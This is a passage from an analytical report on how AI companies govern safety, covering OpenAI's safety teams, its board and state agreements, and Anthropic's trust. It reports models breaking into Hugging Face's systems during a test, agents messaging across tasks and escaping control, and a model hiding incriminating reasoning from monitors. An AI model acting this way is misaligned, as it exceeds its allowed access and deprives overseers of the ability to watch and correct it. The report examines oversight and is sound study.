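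The audits barely measure goodwill, so they can't be used to compare it with structure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. If an engineer at Cohere persuaded a manager to delay a risky release, neither the promise-keeping score nor the governance score would change. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

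New laws may make written commitments even less informative. California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary framework, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had met the commitments in that document.

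## How long safety teams at AI companies have lasted

AI companies often reassign the people who carry out their written safety commitments. Several well-known safety teams have closed, including two at OpenAI that closed within a year and a half of opening, while others have lasted for years. When a team closed, its work usually continued elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can rarely tell how much of it did.

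The table covers nine teams, including some that still exist, because listing only closed teams would make every safety team look short-lived. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

| Team | Dates | Lifespan | Task | Powers | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months | Learn within four years how to make AI far smarter than people safe | A promised share of computing power | OpenAI's wider research division |
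| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Start unclear, closed October 2024 | Unclear | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Advice to executives and the board | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | About 16 months | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | None known | Seven staff moved to other teams |
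| OpenAI, Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still open | Nearly 3 years, or 3 and counting | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design safeguards | Evidence and advice, with final decisions left to leadership | Separate leads for each kind of risk |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Before 2020 to March 2023 | At least 3 years | Help product teams apply Microsoft's AI principles | Advice | Mostly product teams |
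| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 to November 2023 | About 4 years | Find problems such as bias in Meta's AI systems | Little autonomy | Mostly the generative AI product group |
| Google, Ethical AI | About 2017, no public closing date | Unclear | Research the social harms of AI | Research only | A larger responsible AI group from 2021 |
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | 2019, still open | About 7 years | Set company-wide rules | Reviews sensitive uses of AI | Still there |
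| Google DeepMind, technical safety research | About 2016, still open | About 10 years | Research how to make advanced AI safe | Research, while separate councils review releases | A larger safety organisation from 2024 |

Neither Superalignment nor Mission Alignment lasted 18 months. By comparison, under Lewis's survival formula, even the less protected American agencies have about a three in four chance of lasting three years. Nine teams are too few for a reliable survival rate, though, and the table leaves out any team that journalists never wrote about.

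### Teams that left with their leaders

OpenAI's safety teams depended heavily on the people who ran them. The company dissolved Superalignment after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. It closed AGI Readiness when Miles Brundage left, and Mission Alignment when Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Each time, the company lost a committed leader and a team at about the same time, so neither could make up for the loss of the other.

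The work could also move more than once. Brundage told colleagues in his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reprinted, that he and Achiam were transferring some AGI Readiness projects to Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed that team too, about 16 months later. Anyone tracing one of those projects would then have to look for it in a third place. By August 2026 Achiam had also left the company.

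In March 2023 Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, a team that worked with product designers, but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Ethics and Society had about 30 staff in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off those seven while it was hurrying OpenAI's models into its products. The company said it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That could be true even if fewer people were doing the closed team's job, which was to work out what general principles meant for particular products.

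Meta likewise moved most of its Responsible AI staff to a product group in 2023 and said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had already lost people to layoffs that year and reportedly had to negotiate at length with other departments to put its ideas into practice, so closing it probably removed less power than the announcement suggested.

Google's Ethical AI team is harder to classify because it continued after losing the two leaders who had set its direction. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021 and placed the team in a larger group under a new head.

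Google DeepMind's safety researchers have lasted longest, even through DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. Their survival is encouraging, but research groups rarely have to delay a product launch. Management has fewer reasons to close a group that publishes useful papers than one that regularly holds up launches.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

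OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much larger promise. If the company had secured 100 units by that date and had 400 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 5% of the total. If OpenAI had meant to spread them over four years, the team would be getting five units a year, or 1.25% of the total. One person familiar with the team told Kahn, the Fortune journalist, that its members never learned how the company would calculate the share or when they would receive it.

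About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team received nothing close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 total of computing power, and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Nobody has published the figure. OpenAI could argue that it had more than three years left to deliver when the team closed, and the wording did allow it to provide most of the computing power later. But a team that cannot get enough computing power in its first year may close before the rest arrives.

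The Superalignment team could not enforce the promise because executives controlled the budget. The board could have told the executives to honour it, and Sutskever sat on the board when OpenAI made the announcement. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, then reversed his position, and he lost his seat when Altman returned. He never came back to the office, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, so the team lost the leader with the most formal power to defend its budget.

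Outsiders were in an even weaker position to enforce OpenAI's promise of computing power. They had no contract for it, and the company had not committed to a yearly schedule or an independent audit. By contrast, lenders to the English Crown after 1688 had taxes earmarked for their repayment and a Parliament that could inspect the accounts.

In August 2024, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This may have been more generous, since the 20% was no longer limited to the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It was also easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include filters that stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. The Superalignment team no longer existed, so no particular team could complain that it hadn't received its share.

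The 20% in OpenAI's August 2026 announcement is a separate figure that covers only model monitoring. The company could devote that share to monitoring and still give very little to long-term safety research.

### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team came closer to being permanent, because it continued through two changes of leader. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In the framework it published that December, OpenAI (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group.

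In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down about eight months later to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI announced neither change publicly, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group".

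The post of head of preparedness then seems to have been empty for about ten months, longer than Silicon Valley Bank went without a working chief risk officer. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 with a salary of up to $555,000. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who held the post for less than six months. Altman wrote that he and Scandinaro would work closely on changes "across our entire company", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026).

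Having a Preparedness team also did not guarantee enough time for testing. OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing times from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

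Meanwhile, the Safety Advisory Group became the main source of continuity, since it can outlast any head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still lets the company's leadership reject the group's advice, so the group cannot stop a release.

The group's membership is hard to track. In April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal had chaired it for two months of what OpenAI described as a one-year term. The framework published that month did not name the members. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Someone else may already have been chairing the group, since her term should have ended months earlier.

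### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. The company still had a head of preparedness then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

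The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

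OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published its update on 18 August.

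In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, and Scandinaro no longer leads all of it. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. To settle that, an outsider would need to know whether they share a budget and staff, and whether anyone below Jain has the job of comparing all the risks. Jain can do it herself, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

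The change may also have begun earlier than it appears, since OpenAI was already describing preparedness work as spread across several teams in April 2025. Scandinaro may have brought that work back together in 2026, or he may have led a group that was never very unified. It is fairly clear that OpenAI lost a senior post devoted entirely to catastrophic risks, at least for a time, but it is uncertain whether it also lost a team.

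### The Astra pause

About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its most capable model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

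The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. A "significant number" of tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

This is good evidence that a written procedure can still have an effect after a reorganisation. OpenAI had set the threshold before knowing which product it would delay. Somebody still ran the tests in August and took the results to people with the authority to act, and work stopped.

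The framework explains only part of the slowdown. In July it had emerged that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused other work in response, including some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason it gave | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
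| Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and the need for stronger safeguards | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements for training | 28 August |
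| Astra activities that fell short of stricter security requirements | A possible Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework | As each activity met the requirements |

The link to the framework is clearest in the last row. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the training systems. The company might have paused training for that reason without any framework.

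The delay was also short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The safeguards seem to have improved in that time. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read.

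### Who decided?

OpenAI did not say who decided on the pause when it announced it. It wrote only that the test results and expert assessments "led us to conclude" that a Critical rating was possible. TNW noted later that month that the company had not named the decision-maker.

If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership approved them, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process. Neither the announcement of 7 August nor the longer one of 18 August mentions the advisory group. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the changes. He probably had a part in them, but the briefing doesn't establish who had the final say.

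TNW argues that before the reorganisation, a named team was responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold. This probably overstates the team's power, because leadership could already reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The reorganisation may have changed who gathered the evidence but left leadership to decide how to respond.

OpenAI has made it clearer who is responsible for some smaller decisions. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is closer to an organisational right than anything the Preparedness team is known to have had, although the word "expects" leaves engineers some room to continue an expensive run.

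The pause is a weak test of whether the framework could restrain a leader who wanted to ignore it. The Hugging Face incident had just drawn worldwide attention, and Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to OpenAI demanding answers. In May, OpenAI (2026) had publicly explained how its safety practices met new legal requirements in California and the EU, and had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Ignoring the framework three months later would have been embarrassing and possibly unlawful.

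Staff goodwill may also have helped. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). If many of the people running the tests felt the same way, it would have been difficult to hide the result.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework. It plans to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. This could strengthen the rules, since much of the original concerned releases. But the company can also change the thresholds in the new version, and the people it is supposed to restrain will also approve it.

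### Should safety work have its own team?

OpenAI argues that merging safety and research lets safety staff influence a model earlier. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that safety work should have a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when changing it takes a lot of work and the launch date is already set.

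In 2024, some outside safety experts similarly told The Information that keeping the Superalignment team apart from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" dynamic. According to TNW, a central team can also become a place where warnings get filed instead of acted on.

The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. It happened while Preparedness still had its own head, so a dedicated team was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Most of the fixes were engineering changes, such as isolating programs from one another and cutting risky tasks off from the internet. The engineers who run the research systems had to make these changes, though a separate team could recommend them.

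The main objection to spreading safety work out is that safety staff lose independence. As critics of the July merger pointed out, a safety team that reports to the head of research has less power to delay that person's models. NASA had this problem when the shuttle programme paid for its own safety staff. Chen wants OpenAI's safety staff to work close to the engineering, but the Boeing engineers who raised concerns about the 737 MAX did too, and their colleagues explained those concerns away.

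A company that divides the work by subject can also miss dangers that span two subjects. For example, a model might be able to break into the company's computing cluster and use it to train a better version of itself. The cybersecurity lead might accept the model's hacking ability because the cluster contains nothing dangerous, while the self-improvement lead might accept its research ability because it has no access to a cluster. Each judgement would be reasonable on its own, but the company would miss the danger. A single team could make the same mistake, but it would have to put both judgements in one assessment, where somebody might notice the problem.

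Someone also has to keep track of everything the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised". When budgets are tight, subject leads have good reason to defend their own tests, but little reason to defend a promise that no one in particular is responsible for, such as a share of computing power for safety as a whole.

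People who work beside the engineers are better placed to find and fix a problem, but someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date should judge whether it has been fixed. A company could therefore place most of its safety staff in engineering teams and keep a small central body with its own budget, a list of every commitment and the power to stop a release. OpenAI's formal structure is similar, except that its central group can only advise.

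No study has compared AI companies that organise safety work in these different ways, and the Astra pause doesn't show which works better, because accounts disagree about which arrangement OpenAI had at the time. One practical advantage of using a dedicated team to sustain a commitment is that people notice when the team closes. Reporters looked into Superalignment's missing computing power within days of the team's closure. If OpenAI had divided the same work among six research groups from the start, and each had received less than it needed, the shortfall might never have been reported.

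## Boards, trusts and agreements with regulators at AI companies

Several AI companies have set up bodies that are above or outside management, unlike OpenAI's safety teams and advisory group. Some of these bodies have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, halt a release or elect directors. Their resilience has depended largely on who can abolish or overrule them. Google's management ended an advisory council in nine days, and OpenAI's staff and investors forced out most of a board in less than a week. Bodies that outsiders help to protect have lasted longer, although they have faced few public tests.

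### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. The eight members included several academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly because of her opposition to legal protections for transgender people. One of the academics withdrew within days. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had never met.

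The petition asked Google to remove one member, James, but management chose to close the whole council. Management was free to do this because the council had no charter that Google could breach, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Closing the council delayed no product, since it could only give advice. A rule for removing members, like the one Schuett and colleagues propose for AI ethics boards, would at least have given Google a way to handle the complaint about James separately.

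The employees were acting on principle. They cared a lot about who should judge the ethics of Google's AI, and the council ended as a result.

### The OpenAI board's power to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI's board had much more formal power in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business that made ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. They owed their duties to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of investors or anyone else. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

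On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Tasha McCauley, later testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said the directors had not been confident that they were well enough informed to make decisions. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it relied on him for much of what it knew about the company.

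Three days after Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him. By the night of 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

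The directors kept their legal power after the letter and could have refused to resign. But they could not make anyone stay, and they might have ended up governing a company with almost no employees. Ordinarily, 700 people would struggle to find equivalent jobs in a week, but Microsoft made the threat to leave believable by offering to hire all of them. It already had the computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

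Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the company collapsed. Someone with $1 million in shares had a strong reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Others may have signed out of loyalty to him, or because they believed the board was endangering OpenAI's mission, as the letter alleged. The directors gave staff almost no explanation for firing Altman, so even an employee who worried about safety had little reason to side with them.

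The crisis was a good test of the board's formal right to dismiss a leader, but it tested a safety commitment less well. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had done so because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff who threatened to quit over the loss of a popular leader might still accept a board's decision to delay a risky model by three months.

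In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, Mint reports. That December, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would run charitable projects and no longer control the business.

### What California and Delaware obtained

That plan met resistance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, who supervise charities and whom OpenAI could not dismiss. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the two attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation,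 a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general also negotiated protection for the board's Safety and Security Committee. When the committee began in May 2024, it made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee later that year.

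Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

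OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract behind the approval right and any material amendments to it. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Larger steps, such as a sale of control or a new mission for the company, require at least 21 days' notice, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

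The attorney general's right to see an amendment does not include a right to refuse it. But if the nonprofit wanted in 2029 to limit the committee's approval right to public releases, removing its say over training, it would have to tell the attorney general first. The attorney general could then ask the court to find that the committee no longer had the role OpenAI had agreed to. If the company instead began sending the committee its reports a week later than before, OpenAI would probably not have to notify the attorney general.

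The agreement protects the committee better than it protects the committee's members. It names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair, but gives neither him nor the other members a fixed term or any protection against removal.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. If so, they mainly added an outside party with a right to be told about changes and a contract it can enforce. That is still a big addition, because before October 2025 the board that created the committee could have abolished it at its next meeting.

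### One year of compliance

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who regard OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, assessed the company's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" (roughly, no public sign of a breach) on eight. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three. The other four were only partly met, unclear or not yet due. The table shows the commitments that matter most for the committee.

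| What OpenAI agreed to | Rating | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had requested delays |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right by contract | Presumed compliant | It is still a nonprofit committee, but the contract is not public |
| The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair |
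| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | To be determined | No appointment yet |

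The rating on the mission rests on weak evidence, because a serious security failure doesn't show that directors considered profits in their decisions. They may have considered only safety and judged it badly. The rating on staff has stronger support, because the committee consists of part-time directors and the nonprofit hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, mostly to give out grants.

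OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee continues to govern safety practices throughout OpenAI.

Shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares in October 2025. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. A shareholder revolt therefore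 looks like a fairly small threat to the mission, at least compared with the events of November 2023, when people without votes prevailed.

### Has the committee stopped anything?

Kolter declined to answer this question in November 2025, telling O'Brien that the committee's proceedings were confidential. He had to answer it in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also led to delays. He added that nobody had pushed back.

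This is the best public evidence that any AI company's oversight body has used its power over releases. It doesn't include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance might mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for a large sacrifice. The committee is not publicly known to have cancelled a release. It is also unclear whether the two delays came before or after the state agreements, so they don't establish that the agreements made the committee bolder.

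The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 raised a different problem, because the models involved were still being tested. The committee oversees model development as well as release, so it had the authority to act. Not For Private Gain lists several moments when someone could have told the committee about the danger. By May, an OpenAI team had noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

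Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the attack before it became public. Afterwards, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the review (OpenAI, 2026). The committee's role in the August pause of work on Astra is also unclear.

A few part-time directors could hardly have kept up with events this fast. To step in between 27 June and 7 July, they would have needed either someone inside OpenAI whose job was to alert them or staff of their own who could read the incident reports. Without either, they depend on employees volunteering information. OpenAI's committee is more independent than the shuttle programme's safety staff were, but it has no staff of its own inside the company.

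Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have had the committee in mind. But his description of the nonprofit is still odd, because it can halt the company's releases.

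### Who sits on both boards

When OpenAI's new structure began, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that these directors largely defer to Altman. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, worried that the committee had real power but might lack the will to use it under commercial pressure.

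On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He is only an observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit director who is not also a company director, about six weeks before the deadline.

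Christiano seems unlikely to approve every proposal that comes to OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. If the committee's other three members from 2025 are still serving, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano. The *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that one of those three, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Such an interest gives a director a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, though he could still vote to stop a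 dangerous model.

Even directors who serve only the nonprofit oversee an organisation that gains when the company does. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee towards speed. A richer Foundation can also give more to charity, so a director might sincerely believe that a faster release served the mission.

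### When the outside party goes to court

In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

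California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's objection has some merit, since Anthropic also discovered that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

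The state brought its claims under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply even to businesses that have never signed an agreement with an attorney general. If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, the regular meetings that OpenAI had promised the attorney general's office did not produce the information the state wanted. The agreement may have mattered less here than the state's own powers. An attorney general can also lose interest or be voted out, so California's attention to OpenAI depends partly on who holds the office.

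### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets outsiders help choose its directors instead of giving them a vote on its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, an arrangement Anthropic set out again in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trustees may not directly hold company stock. This rule avoids one of the conflicts at OpenAI. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, with Christiano among the first trustees, it said the trustees would choose their own successors, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards.

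Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other decisions through a company they own. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

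Public shareholders will therefore have almost no way to push Anthropic towards profit, which addresses part of Tallarita's concern about investors. But the founders' share does not restrain the founders, and the trust is the main check on them. The share gives lasting legal force to the judgement of the seven founders, so it would protect Anthropic's safety commitments only as long as they wanted to keep them.

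The trust's power has no end date, but it can be changed. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would normally agree any changes with the board or the other shareholders. A "failsafe" also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

If a rule like that still applies and the founders' share counts towards it, the founders could not pass an amendment alone, but they could block any they disliked, because the other shareholders have only 49.9% of the vote. The trust would be most exposed if the founders and the largest investors both wanted something the trustees opposed, which is also when an independent board majority would be most valuable.

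Anthropic's trust works more slowly than OpenAI's committee. Suppose Anthropic planned to release a model in two weeks and the trustees thought it was unsafe. They could try to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them to change the board's decision, but they have no known power to stop the release themselves. The trust is better suited to correcting a board that has cared less about safety for a year or two, because the trustees have time to elect different directors.

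### What the trust did in February 2026

Anthropic's trust had a chance to defend a written commitment in February 2026, when the company dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The trust had no veto, because under Anthropic's safety framework the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the trust. There is no public record that the trustees objected or that a director lost a seat over the change.

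The trustees may have agreed with the change to Anthropic's safety framework. Besides pointing to its competitors, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave it less able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped when it wrote the first version in 2023, and some security measures that the old framework required for future models were probably beyond any single company's ability.

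Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety goals. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. A trustee could reasonably have thought that the new framework would make the world safer than a promise Anthropic might break under pressure. A trustee could also have thought that the old promise was valuable because it was hard to keep, and that it was meant to withstand competition.

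The trust's purpose is consistent with both views, since the trust exists to make Anthropic serve humanity's long-term interests, not to enforce any particular promise. To make its promise to pause as durable as the English Crown's promises to its lenders after 1688, Anthropic would have needed a rule preventing the board from removing the promise without the trustees' consent, and the trustees might still have consented.

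The trustees' silence makes the episode hard to interpret. Written reasons would have shown whether they had examined the arguments or deferred to management, and would have been a very small burden on Anthropic. OpenAI's committee has been just as silent. Its two formal requests for a delay became public through Musk's lawsuit and might otherwise still be secret.

### Meta's Oversight Board

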